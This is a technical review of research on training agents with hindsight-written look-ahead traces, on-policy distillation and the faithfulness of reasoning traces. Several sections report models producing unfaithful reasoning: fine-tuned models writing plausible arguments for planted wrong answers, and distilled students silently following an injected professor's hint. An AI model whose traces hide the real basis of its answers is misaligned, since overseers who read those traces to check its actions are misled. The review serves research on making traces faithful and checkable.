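Look-ahead traces could help agents as well as world models. An agent that writes down the result it expects from each action before taking it might drop a bad plan without trying it. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to do this while it searched Wikipedia or solved mathematics problems with code. After fine-tuning on such traces, the model wrote its forecasts in the right format almost every time, but its results hardly improved. They call this the format-capability gap.

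### Foresight in form only

The teacher is DeepSeek V3.1, a far larger model than the student. It receives one step of a recorded session and everything that happened afterwards, then writes a short forecast of the steps to come, notes what the agent still lacks, and estimates the chance of success as a percentage. The student learns to write the forecast and the recorded action from the history alone. The method applies hindsight rationalisation to a whole plan instead of a single next state.

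Training has three stages:

1. In mid-training, which falls between general pre-training and fine-tuning, the student learns from about 200 billion tokens of recorded agent sessions. The teacher's forecasts appear at random steps, mostly in research and mathematics sessions.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, the student learns to write a forecast in a fixed format before it acts. This stage uses about 4,000 search sessions and 2,000 mathematics sessions.
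3. In reinforcement learning, the student earns rewards for correct final answers, for forecast keywords that turn up later in the session, and for accurate confidence.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues mid-trained another copy of the model on the same sessions without the forecasts to test whether the first stage matters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over seven sets of search questions and three years of AIME problems. The reinforcement learning here rewards only task success.

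| Forecasts in mid-training | Forecasts in fine-tuning | Search, fine-tuned | Search, after reinforcement learning | AIME, fine-tuned | AIME, after reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 38.2 | 46.1 | 9.3 | 28.0 |
| No | Yes | 37.4 | 47.0 | 10.0 | 28.0 |
| Yes | No | 39.9 | 45.2 | 10.1 | 27.8 |
| Yes | Yes | 41.8 | 49.1 | 11.4 | 28.4 |

Without forecasts in mid-training, adding them to fine-tuning raised or lowered the scores by less than a point. The changes on search were similarly small for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, between −1.3 and +0.3 points. With forecasts in both stages, the search score after reinforcement learning was 3.9 points higher than with forecasts in mid-training alone. The rewards for keywords and confidence raised the final scores to 50.6 on search and 29.5 on AIME.

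These scores measure task success, so they don't show whether the forecasts were accurate. Accurate forecasts that didn't help the agent choose would produce the same scores. The only direct evidence of bad forecasts is a handful of examples. The amount of training data also differed greatly, since the forecasts added about 3 billion tokens to mid-training, while fine-tuning used only a few thousand sessions. A 2B model may need far more look-ahead traces than fine-tuning provided, whichever stage they come in.

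The experiment isn't evidence against hindsight as a source of data, since the teacher also saw what happened next when it wrote the mid-training forecasts. The teacher's prompt includes a "no spoilers" rule, under which it should write "expect to find a candidate name" instead of the name. The rule doesn't always work. One sample question is about a reggae musician known as the "Bob Marley of Africa", and the forecast names Alpha Blondy before the agent has searched for anything. DeepSeek may have known the name without hindsight, but a 2B student may not know it.

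The teacher's confidence has a similar problem. The prompt describes the future as a verified path to success, so the teacher estimates the odds of plans that it knows worked. In the published search samples, its estimates are between 85% and 100%. Reinforcement learning corrects this with a reward based on what happens to the student's own attempts. If $q$ is the student's stated confidence and $I$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

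$$R = I - (q - I)^2.$$

A student that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.27 if it states 90%, so it does best by stating its confidence honestly. The keyword reward is easier to get without foresight. For a question about the theatre company Litsedei, one training example lists "information", "retrieval", "co-founder", "Litsedei" and "theatre", which would probably turn up in any sensible search. Removing this reward lowered the search score by only half a point.

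Zhang, Zhou and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they conclude that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can bring out an ability the model already has but struggle to add a new one. According to *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026), fine-tuning on valid sequences of actions is enough for a model to represent which actions are possible and some facts about the current state. The model learned more when the sequences covered a wide range of states, as random walks do. One of Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' own comparisons is also evidence against their conclusion.

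### Showing the model where other actions lead

That comparison uses a method from *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), in which an agent tries its own actions and learns to predict the states that follow, without copying written forecasts. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues applied the method to their model that had seen no forecasts in mid-training. After reinforcement learning, it scored 48.4% on search and 28.6% on AIME. The model that had forecasts in both earlier stages scored 49.1% and 28.4%. So practice on real transitions gave nearly the same result without billions of tokens of forecasts.

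*Agent Learning via Early Experience* also describes a method in which the model compares what happened after the expert's action with what happened after several alternatives, then explains why the expert's action was better. The student learns to produce the explanation and the action from the current state alone.

Suppose the user in the basket example wants to spend less than £35 and still buy the lamp. Tapping the bin beside the socks leaves the lamp and a total of £30. Tapping the other bin leaves only the socks. An explanation based on both outcomes might read:

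> Removing the socks brings the total to £30. Removing the lamp would also bring it under £35, but the user wants the lamp.

The undo strip appears after either tap, so it gives the model no reason to prefer one. A good explanation would leave it out. Comparing the alternatives should therefore reduce how often explanations leak surprises that follow all of them. It doesn't help with a surprise that follows only one, such as a message that happens to arrive after the first tap.

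The method also needs an environment in which the agent can go back and try a different action. gWorld's recordings show only what followed the tap the user made. A developer could use a world model to predict the other outcomes, but its mistakes would then carry over into the explanations.

In *Dyna-Think* (2025), the teacher also sees the outcome before writing, but it writes about the student's own mistakes. The student simulates the result of an action, then trains on critiques of its wrong simulations. This helped the student more than plain next-state prediction did. One likely reason is that a critique focuses on the error. Li and colleagues note that a web page can run to thousands of tokens while a typical action changes only a few elements, so a student that must reproduce the whole page trains mostly on unchanged text. Some web models therefore predict only the changes, but this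 format loses accuracy fastest as plans get longer.

A critique, like a repair of the student's draft, can still treat a reasonable guess as a mistake because it turned out wrong, and it gives the student no way to distinguish bad reasoning from bad luck.

### Scoring the student's own words

In on-policy distillation, the student reasons and acts without access to the outcome. Only the model that scores the student's words is given the outcome, so no model writes with hindsight.

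Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called TRIAL. The scorer is a frozen copy of the student, so no larger model is involved. One of their examples comes from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, in which the agent has to move an apple:

1. The agent reads the task and the history, writes some reasoning, and chooses to take apple 1 from cabinet 1.
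2. The simulation replies that the agent has picked up the apple.
3. The frozen copy calculates the probability of each token in the agent's response from the original prompt.
4. It calculates the same probabilities again with the simulation's reply added to the prompt.

The score of each token $y$ is the difference between its two log-probabilities,

$$\Delta = \log \pi(y \mid \text{history},\, \text{result}) - \log \pi(y \mid \text{history}),$$

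limited to the range from −2 to 2. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of "take" rises from 50% to 80% once the result is visible. Its score is then $\ln(0.8/0.5) \approx 0.47$, and training makes the word more likely in this situation. If the agent had also written that the cabinet was probably locked, the probability of "locked" might fall from 20% to 5%. Its score would be −1.39, and training would make it less likely.

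TRIAL also weights each step of a session by the average absolute value of its scores, divided by the same average over the whole session. Three equally long steps with averages of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 get weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Ordinary GRPO training continues alongside, rewarding sessions that complete the task.

In the basket example, this method could not train the student to mention the undo strip unless the student had already mentioned it by chance. Both this method and a repair that starts from the student's own draft are closer to the ideal posterior than a teacher's look-ahead trace is.

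But the result can reveal the action as well as its merits. A reply that the agent has picked up the apple makes "take apple" easy to guess, and a reply that it has picked up a useless knife would do the same for "take knife". A high score may therefore mean only that the action's wording matches the result. Zheng and colleagues say that the size of the scores doesn't measure how much a step contributed to success. In the successful sessions they examined, steps where the agent picked something up had the largest weights. Those steps may be important, but their results also tend to name the object. GRPO has to supply the information about whether picking it up was useful.

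The table gives Qwen3-1.7B's success rates in percent. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and the two ALFWorld columns are for separate sets of games.

| Training | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | WebShop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO alone | 62.9 | 58.2 | 56.4 |
| With hindsight scores, equal weights | 60.0 | 57.5 | 62.8 |
| With hindsight scores, weights shuffled between steps | 66.4 | 64.2 | 56.8 |
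| TRIAL | 68.6 | 68.7 | 75.2 |

TRIAL did best on all three test sets, but hindsight scores with equal weights helped only on WebShop. Shuffled weights also beat equal weights by over 6 points on both ALFWorld sets, which is odd because shuffling removes the link between a step and its weight. Zheng and colleagues ran each method once, and the ALFWorld sets have only 140 and 134 games, so several points of each difference could be due to chance. The 18.8-point gain over GRPO on WebShop, which has 500 test tasks, is harder to attribute to chance. With Qwen2.5-3B, the gain on WebShop was only 3.2 points, while the ALFWorld scores rose by more than 20 points. Other methods that score with hindsight did about as well as TRIAL on that model.

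### Showing the future video only to the scorer

TRIAL's tests don't include a comparison with supervised fine-tuning on look-ahead traces. *World Models Meet Language Models* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. The student model, Qwen3.5-9B, is given one picture and answers a multiple-choice question about what will happen next. Some pictures show mazes or box-pushing puzzles, and others are frames from real videos. The student can call a separate video model to simulate the future, then decides whether to rely on the result.

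In the first stage, the student learns to imitate examples of this process that Gemini 3.1 Pro writes after seeing the true future video and the correct answer. This is ordinary hindsight rationalisation from a larger teacher. In the second stage, the student works from the picture alone. At each decision in its attempt, such as whether to simulate or trust a clip, the training program tries several options and has the student finish from each one.

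Qwen3.6-27B, which sees the true video and the answer, then grades the results. An attempt earns a point for a correct answer and is penalized for each simulation, for trusting a misleading clip, and for rejecting a useful one. The student learns to prefer the options with higher grades. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 25%.

| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | Puzzles | Real scenes |
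| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.2 | 39.8 |
| Imitating Gemini's traces | 61.8 | 59.6 |
| The same, then GRPO | 63.5 | 61.2 |
| The same, then grading with the true video | 72.3 | 70.4 |

Grading added over 10 points after imitation, while GRPO added less than 2, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain from grading. But imitation produced most of the total improvement, almost three quarters of it on the puzzles. Imitation also taught the student the format and the correct answers to thousands of similar questions, so the traces themselves may explain only part of that improvement. The results support adding grading to hindsight traces, but don't show that grading could replace them.

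The imitating student asked for a simulation on only 23% of the questions, compared with 42.5% after grading. Perhaps a teacher that already knows the answer rarely shows why a simulation would be needed. Grading also helped more when it depended on the consequences of each option. A student that learned only which options the informed model preferred, without weighting them by how the attempts turned out, scored 66.4% on the puzzles.

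*Learning Video Foresight Reasoning from Unlabeled Videos via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (November 2026) needs no larger scorer, because the model scores its own answers with the true future clip in its prompt. The method then compares those scores with scores obtained using a clip from an unrelated video. Both prompts contain a clip, so the general effect of having something extra in the prompt should largely cancel out, as it should with Baumann and colleagues' pair of teachers.

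### Scores can leak too

The outcome can still affect training even when the student's text is unchanged. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) found this in *SD-Search*, where they trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Each model acted as its own scorer.

The agent makes five attempts at each question. The scorer then receives a summary of all five, which marks each attempt as correct or incorrect, and calculates its own probabilities for the words of each search query. Training moves the agent's probabilities towards the scorer's for those words only, and GRPO trains the rest of the agent's output.

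If the summary includes the documents the agent found and its later reasoning, the scorer can get the answer from them and gives searching a low score. The agent then learns to search less, although it still needs the documents. To prevent this, Ma and colleagues mask everything in the summary except the queries and the correct-or-incorrect labels.

Without the mask, the 3B model's average score fell from 42.8% to 39.8%, slightly below the 40.5% reported for AutoRefine, a similar method without hindsight. The drop was largest on questions that take several searches. Showing the scorer only the documents from the current search lowered the score even more, by 3.4 points.

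The mask doesn't remove all leakage. Suppose the question is when the co-founder of a theatre company was born. The agent's first query searches for the co-founder, and its second searches for that person's date of birth by name. If the summary keeps both queries, the name is in the scorer's input when it scores the first one. The scorer may then favour going straight to the second query, which the agent couldn't have written yet. Ma and colleagues don't measure this effect.

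They found that scoring the agent's reasoning and answers as well as its queries lowered performance by 0.7 points. They suspect that a scorer that knows the outcome is too confident about reasoning and answers and discourages exploration, as teachers that see the solution seem to do in mathematics. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* also cites evidence that the probability an informed model assigns to a text doesn't have to reflect whether the text is correct.

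SD-Search compares well with supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's data. Thinker, which trains on examples built with a 72B teacher, scored 43.0% at 3B, about the same as SD-Search, and 45.2% at 7B, where SD-Search scored 47.6%. The training data and procedures differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison of scoring and imitation, but it does show that a 7B agent can do well on these questions without a larger teacher.

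Scoring can also make a student overconfident about outcomes that nobody could predict. For the tap that leads to screen A 70% of the time and to screen B 30% of the time, a student that imitates look-ahead traces learns the right odds. Many scoring methods instead minimise the KL divergence from the student to the informed scorer. The best student for that purpose is

$$p^\star(r) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\sum_{s'} P(s')\, \log q(r \mid s')\Big),$$

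where $q$ is the scorer's distribution over traces and $P$ gives the odds of each screen. If the scorer gives 99% to the prediction that matches the screen it saw, the student learns to predict A about 86% of the time. The student pays a heavy penalty for predicting B whenever A happens, and this pushes it towards the commoner outcome. Its single guesses become more accurate, but it predicts B only 14% of the time.

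### Predicting what might go wrong

Hindsight can also train an agent's predictions about a whole task. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), before starting a task, an agent lists the mistakes it is likely to make. If the attempt fails, a copy of the same model sees the full record, the correct answer and, where available, a description of the error, then scores the list. Training moves the agent's predictions towards those of the informed copy. After training, the agent doesn't have to write the list.

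This addition raised Qwen3.5-4B's success rate on ALFWorld from 67.8% with GRPO alone to 71.0%, and its WebShop score from 77.2 to 83.1. The 9B model gained 1.1 points on ALFWorld and 6.1 on WebShop. Each model's average score on three mathematics tests rose by about 10 points.

The method can learn from a task even when every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, whereas GRPO learns nothing in these cases because it works by comparing attempts at the same task. When a 2B model was learning to code, the attempts all failed or all succeeded in 98% of the groups, and GRPO ended with no successes. With the added predictions, the model reached 60.6% on its training problems. However, the informed copy is given the correct answer, while GRPO uses only whether each attempt was right. Some of the gain may therefore come from information about the answers rather than better foresight.

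Zhang, Chen and colleagues also audited individual cases to see what the hindsight contained. One case involves a rule of interaction that no one could infer from the task description. This is leakage, but like the undo strip, the rule is worth learning if it also holds in later cases, unlike the name of the cabinet that held the apple in one game.

The audit also found a wrong forecast. In a task to move two objects, the agent could carry only one at a time, but it forecast that the destination could hold only one at a time. Later training can correct such an error, but an agent that states the forecast before acting may follow it for the whole task.

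Trained models rarely did better when they wrote out their forecasts before acting. Of four tested in ALFWorld, one gained 5 points and the others changed by at most 1.4 points (11 successes in 800 attempts). In Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' search experiments, by contrast, mid-training on forecasts helped only when fine-tuning also taught the model to write them.

The researchers tried a version that also predicts what knowledge a task will require, using successful attempts. During training, the gap between the agent and the informed copy shrank by 30% to 47% for predictions about mistakes but hardly changed for predictions about knowledge. They take this to mean that the knowledge predictions are redundant. It may also be that the agent could learn the useful knowledge only by doing the task, in which case training could not close the gap.

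### When the teacher's probabilities are unavailable

Most of these scoring methods train a model on itself, so they don't transfer anything from a stronger one.

| Method | Student size | Model that sees the outcome | Needs that model's token probabilities? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang, Zhou and colleagues | 2B | DeepSeek V3.1, much larger | No |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1.7B and 3B | A copy of the student | Yes |
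| Zhou, Tao and colleagues | 9B | Gemini 3.1 Pro, then Qwen3.6-27B | Only for choices from a fixed list |
| Ma and colleagues | 3B and 7B | A copy of the student | Yes |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 4B and 9B | A copy of the student | Yes |

Developers usually can't get a closed frontier model's probability for every token of a student's text. Without those probabilities, the model can write traces or grade finished attempts, but it can't serve as the scorer in TRIAL. Many closed models also hide their reasoning, so developers can see only what the models did.

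*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda et al., 2026) gets around this by showing the frontier model's actions to a copy of the student. The copy's probabilities are always available, and the larger model contributes only the information in the prompt. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) uses a similar setup in mathematics, where Qwen3-4B acts as its own teacher after reading text from a 35B model.

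Penaloza and colleagues used DeepSeek-chat-v3.1 as their frontier model because its reasoning is visible, which let them compare their methods with training on that reasoning. The students, including Qwen3-8B, learned to plan trips and handle customer service requests by calling software tools. Depending on the version, the copy received DeepSeek's full tool calls, only the tools' names, or a hint that the student's own model wrote from the record.

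In their main method, π-Distill, the informed copy carries out the task and the student learns from its attempts. The same parameters serve both roles. The copy, written $\pi_T$, trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S),$$

where $R$ is the reward for the task, $\pi_S$ is the student without the extra information, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages anything the student would have been very unlikely to write, which an ordinary look-ahead prompt doesn't do. In a second method, the student carries out the task itself, and a similar penalty keeps it close to the informed copy.

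Penaloza and colleagues report that π-Distill beat the usual combination of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, even when it had access to DeepSeek's reasoning. The second method did so only in some cases. They also found that smaller models often can't make good use of the extra information at first, which is why π-Distill trains the informed copy along with the student.

Full tool calls can leak information that the copy should have to look up. Suppose the frontier model looked up a customer by email and then opened order 33. A copy that sees both calls could open order 33 immediately, without looking up the customer. The task would still succeed, so the reward wouldn't discourage the shortcut. The KL penalty would, because a student that hadn't seen the order number would almost never guess it. Showing only the tool names removes the number, but the copy then has to work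 out which customer and which order to look up.

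## Do the student's explanations show how it makes its predictions?

People who oversee an AI agent often read its reasoning traces to find out why it is about to do something. This works only if the traces are faithful, meaning that they describe what led the model to its prediction or action. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which means that the trace convinces a reader, and with usefulness, which means that writing the trace makes the prediction more accurate.

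In the basket example, a student might write that a bin icon deletes the item next to it, so the socks will disappear. The trace is plausible and the prediction is right, but the student may have learned only that tapping any small icon at the edge of a list removes that row. If so, it will also predict a deletion when the icon is a pencil for changing the quantity, and a reader could not have foreseen that error from its earlier traces.

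A trace can be wrong even when the answer is right. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) used fixed rules to write traces for questions about a supplied text. Some students trained on correct traces and others on traces that cited the wrong facts, but the training answers were correct in both cases. On questions about events that overlap in time, Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.9% after training on the wrong traces, 52.9% after the correct ones and 60.3% with no traces. One Llama student cited a man's job at an air force college in 1959, then correctly named the museum where he worked in the 1960s. Correct traces led to better scores than wrong ones on a set of web search questions and with a larger student, so false content isn't always harmless.

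The same researchers asked 100 people to rate how well traces helped readers understand the answer. The rule-written traces scored 4.86 out of 5, and long traces by DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model than the students, scored 3.31. Yet R1's traces produced the most accurate student in every case but one. Neither the ratings nor the accuracy scores measure faithfulness.

An unfaithful trace can do harm even when the answer is right. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), an audit of distilled medical models, points out that people may read or reuse the trace as a medical rationale.

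### The teacher's trace and the student's

The teacher writes its look-ahead trace after seeing the outcome, so the trace can't have influenced that outcome. The student writes its trace before its prediction, and every token of the predicted screen depends on both the trace and the input. The student's traces can therefore shape its predictions, even though it was trained on after-the-fact explanations.

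Even when a model writes its trace before its prediction, it may already favour an outcome and use the trace to argue for it. Lee and colleagues' student models seemed to do this in mathematics after training on traces that opened with the answer. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) produced the effect on purpose by fine-tuning models to associate particular multiple-choice questions with wrong answers. When the models then reasoned about those questions, some wrote a plausible argument for the planted answer. Small models did so more often than large ones, and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so more often than models trained with reinforcement learning. The distilled and reinforcement-learning models come partly from different model families, so distillation may not be the only cause of that difference.

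A trace can also influence the prediction while giving a false reason for it. A student trained on invented reasons for recorded clicks could easily produce such traces.

### Editing a trace to test its influence

Researchers test influence by changing the trace and checking whether the prediction follows. Suppose a student sees a photo app and a tap on three dots, and writes:

> The user tapped the three dots. A menu will open below them, with options to share or delete the photo.

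A developer keeps the screenshot and the tap, but changes the trace to:

> The user tapped the three dots. A dialogue box will open, asking whether to delete the photo.

The student then writes the next screen from the edited trace. If it draws a dialogue box in 90 of 100 samples, compared with 2 before the edit, the trace controls the prediction. If it still draws a menu, it is predicting from the screenshot rather than the trace. The developer should also test a rewording of the original trace that keeps its meaning, in case unfamiliar wording alone changes the prediction.

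Deleting the trace is a simpler test, but the result is harder to interpret. A student that always trained with a trace may do badly without one just because the format is new. If a test corrupts a step in the middle, later steps may still contain the original conclusion, so *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cuts off everything after the corrupted step.

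A student trained on look-ahead traces should pass the editing test easily, because its traces name the next screen and it only has to draw what they describe. Passing doesn't show why it wrote "menu". To find out, the developer has to edit the input, for example by replacing the three dots with a plus sign, and let the student write a new trace. If the student explains that a plus sign opens a menu and draws the same menu, the icon probably wasn't the reason for either prediction.

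### Training a student to follow its trace

*SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to make students depend on their explanations. The teacher, a 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, saw the correct answers to commonsense questions and wrote explanations for 3-billion-parameter T5 students. The teacher's ordinary explanations were often uninformative. For example, when asked why frost in Texas in September would be unusual, it wrote that frost can occur then but is unusual.

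To get better explanations, they made the teacher prefer words that fit the correct answer $a^*$ better than a wrong answer $a'$. At each step it chose the token $t$ with the highest value of

$$\log P(t \mid a^*) + \log \frac{P(t \mid a^*)}{P(t \mid a')},$$

where both probabilities also depend on the question and the text so far. For the frost question, the teacher now wrote that frost usually comes in winter. In a sample of 100 explanations, the share that annotators judged to support the answer rose from 48% to 63%. This method deliberately makes the trace depend more on the answer, whereas Peng and colleagues' skeletons are meant to make it depend less. It may therefore make explanations more relevant and leakage worse at the same time.

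The teacher also wrote explanations for wrong answers. The student received the question with one of these explanations and learned to give the wrong answer it supported. The question alone no longer determined the answer, so the student had to use the explanation. A tag marked these examples so the student wouldn't confuse them with ordinary ones.

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested the students by randomly replacing half the tokens in the students' traces. On CommonsenseQA, this lowered the accuracy of a student trained on human-written explanations by only 1.1 points, so its answers had mostly not depended on its traces. The students trained with both changes lost more accuracy from damaged traces and gained more from improved ones, while their ordinary accuracy stayed about the same. Larger students were more accurate but depended less on their traces.

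### Scores that reward restating the answer

Wang, Wang and colleagues also scored each trace by how much it helped another model guess the student's answer. Like Lin and colleagues' measure of usefulness, scores of this kind reward a trace for restating the answer. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, tried to correct for this in three steps:

1. A small model predicts the answer from the trace alone, and the method marks the words it relied on. A small model is unlikely to follow the reasoning, so these words probably give the answer away.
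2. Another model rewrites the marked words to suit each possible answer.
3. An evaluator trains on all the versions, with a penalty that discourages it from using the marked words.

The score is the average amount by which the trace $r$ raises the evaluator's log-probability for the correct answer $y$ to question $x$, or $\log p(y \mid x, r) - \log p(y \mid x)$. The table shows scores on yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The plain score uses the same formula without the correction.

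| Trace | Plain score | RORA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant facts, such as "People can ride horses" | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| The same facts, plus "The answer is True" | 0.673 | 0.119 |
| The question and answer reworded as a statement | 0.505 | 0.043 |
| "The answer is True" | 0.673 | 0.038 |

On the plain score, a bare statement of the answer beats the facts by a wide margin. RORA reverses that order.

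Neither score would suit look-ahead traces, because neither measures whether the student could have inferred the details in a trace. These traces are meant to describe the next screen, but RORA would count "the socks will disappear" as giving away the answer. The plain score would favour a trace that mentions the undo strip, even if the student could not have inferred it, because that trace fits the real screen best.

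More recent filters have limits too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that plausible but logically invalid rationalisations may still get past the one in HEAL.

### Trying the reasoning on similar problems

A correct answer can't show whether the reasoning produced it. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove this with a basic rule of probability. The chance of seeing trace $r$ and answer $y$ for question $x$ is

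$$P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r) = P(y \mid x)\,P(r \mid x, y).$$

A model that reasons and then answers can produce exactly the same data as one that picks an answer and then writes a trace to fit it, so a filter that only checks answers can't distinguish them.

Their alternative is to intervene, by applying the reasoning to other problems:

1. A model solves a problem in words and writes a short program with the same steps. For a farmer who collects 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, the program calculates (16 − 3 − 4) × 2.
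2. The method finds three problems with the same structure and puts their numbers into the program. For 40 gallons of milk, with 5 for the family, 10 for the calves and the rest sold at $3, it calculates (40 − 5 − 10) × 3.
3. The method keeps the original reasoning only if the program gets all three new problems right.

A trace that only restates its answer fails, because 18 is the wrong answer to the milk problem. When a step needs general knowledge, a model answers small questions inside the program.

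Ye and colleagues put the surviving examples in prompts and didn't train students on them. The table gives scores in percent for Qwen2.5-7B, prompted with examples of its own reasoning. The harder version of GSM8K has new numbers and two extra clauses per problem, and DROP tests reasoning about passages of text.

| Examples in the prompt | GSM8K | Harder GSM8K | DROP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 91.6 | 58.1 | 72.7 |
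| Correct answers, with programs | 84.9 | 62.1 | 79.2 |
| Passed the test on similar problems, with programs | 91.7 | 65.3 | 80.5 |

The headline gain of 7 points on the harder problems is the difference between the top and bottom rows, and more than half of it comes from adding programs to the examples. The test itself added 6.8, 3.2 and 1.3 points compared with examples in the same format.

The test measures whether a method transfers, not whether the model used it. A teacher that knows the answer can write a sound derivation afterwards that would pass. Ye and colleagues accept this and call passing necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. I doubt it is even necessary, because a model can reach a right answer by a method that works only by luck, and an accurate account of that method would fail.

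Transfer may matter more than faithfulness when choosing training data. A developer could check a look-ahead trace's claim about bin icons and undo strips against other recorded taps on bin icons.

### What tests of distilled students have found

Students distilled from DeepSeek-R1 seem to use their reasoning traces more than other models do. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers before and after reasoning on multiple-choice questions about common sense, logic and science. The distilled students, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters, changed their answer 65% of the time, compared with 25% for ordinary chat models and 24% for larger reasoning models.

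The researchers also added a line to the question in which a Stanford professor recommends a randomly chosen option. Some distilled students switched to that option without mentioning the professor, and their confidence in it rose as the trace went on, which suggests that the trace influenced the answer. Some other reasoning models favoured the option from the start and correctly credited the professor, but their traces had little influence on the answer.

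Distilled students are easy to influence, which is also a weakness. When Wang, Li and colleagues appended a false expert opinion to models' traces, the distilled students followed it more often than models trained with reinforcement learning did. Planted memories also swayed the distilled students more easily. Both results fit Lewis-Lim and colleagues' finding that distilled students start out less certain of their answers.

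Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, examined the internals of nine models to find when the correct answer became probable. In only 61.9% of steps, this matched the point at which the trace stated the answer. Most of the mismatched steps barely changed the correct answer's probability, and replacing their text left accuracy almost unchanged. In three pairs of models with the same architecture, distillation from R1 improved the match in timing at 14 billion parameters, worsened it at 32 billion and made no difference at 7 billion. The method tracks only the correct answer, so it can't detect a model settling early on a wrong one.

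Another test changes the evidence and has the student write a new trace. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked the student, Qwen3-4B, questions about scientific papers, then edited one fact in each paper so that the correct answer changed. The teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The last column of the table counts only questions that the student had answered correctly from the original paper.

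| Training | Correct on original paper (%) | Correct on edited paper (%) | Kept the old answer (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 |
| Teacher's traces with correct answers | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 |
| The same, with the key passage marked for the teacher | 60.6 | 52.6 | 14.8 |

Ordinary distillation made the student more accurate but less responsive to the evidence it was given. Responsiveness fell most where the student already favoured the original answer without reading the paper. After on-policy distillation, the paper supported 57.0% of the student's claims, down from 69.8%.

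Marking the key passage for the teacher reversed the damage. The mark is privileged information, but the student can find the same passage in its own input, which it can't do with the undo strip.

No published study appears to have run any of these tests on a student trained on look-ahead traces. *SCOTT* comes closest, because its teacher saw the correct answers, but its students were much older models answering commonsense questions. gWorld would be a good model to test first. A developer could change "menu" to "dialogue box" in the trace and see what the model draws, then change the icon in the screenshot and see what the model writes.
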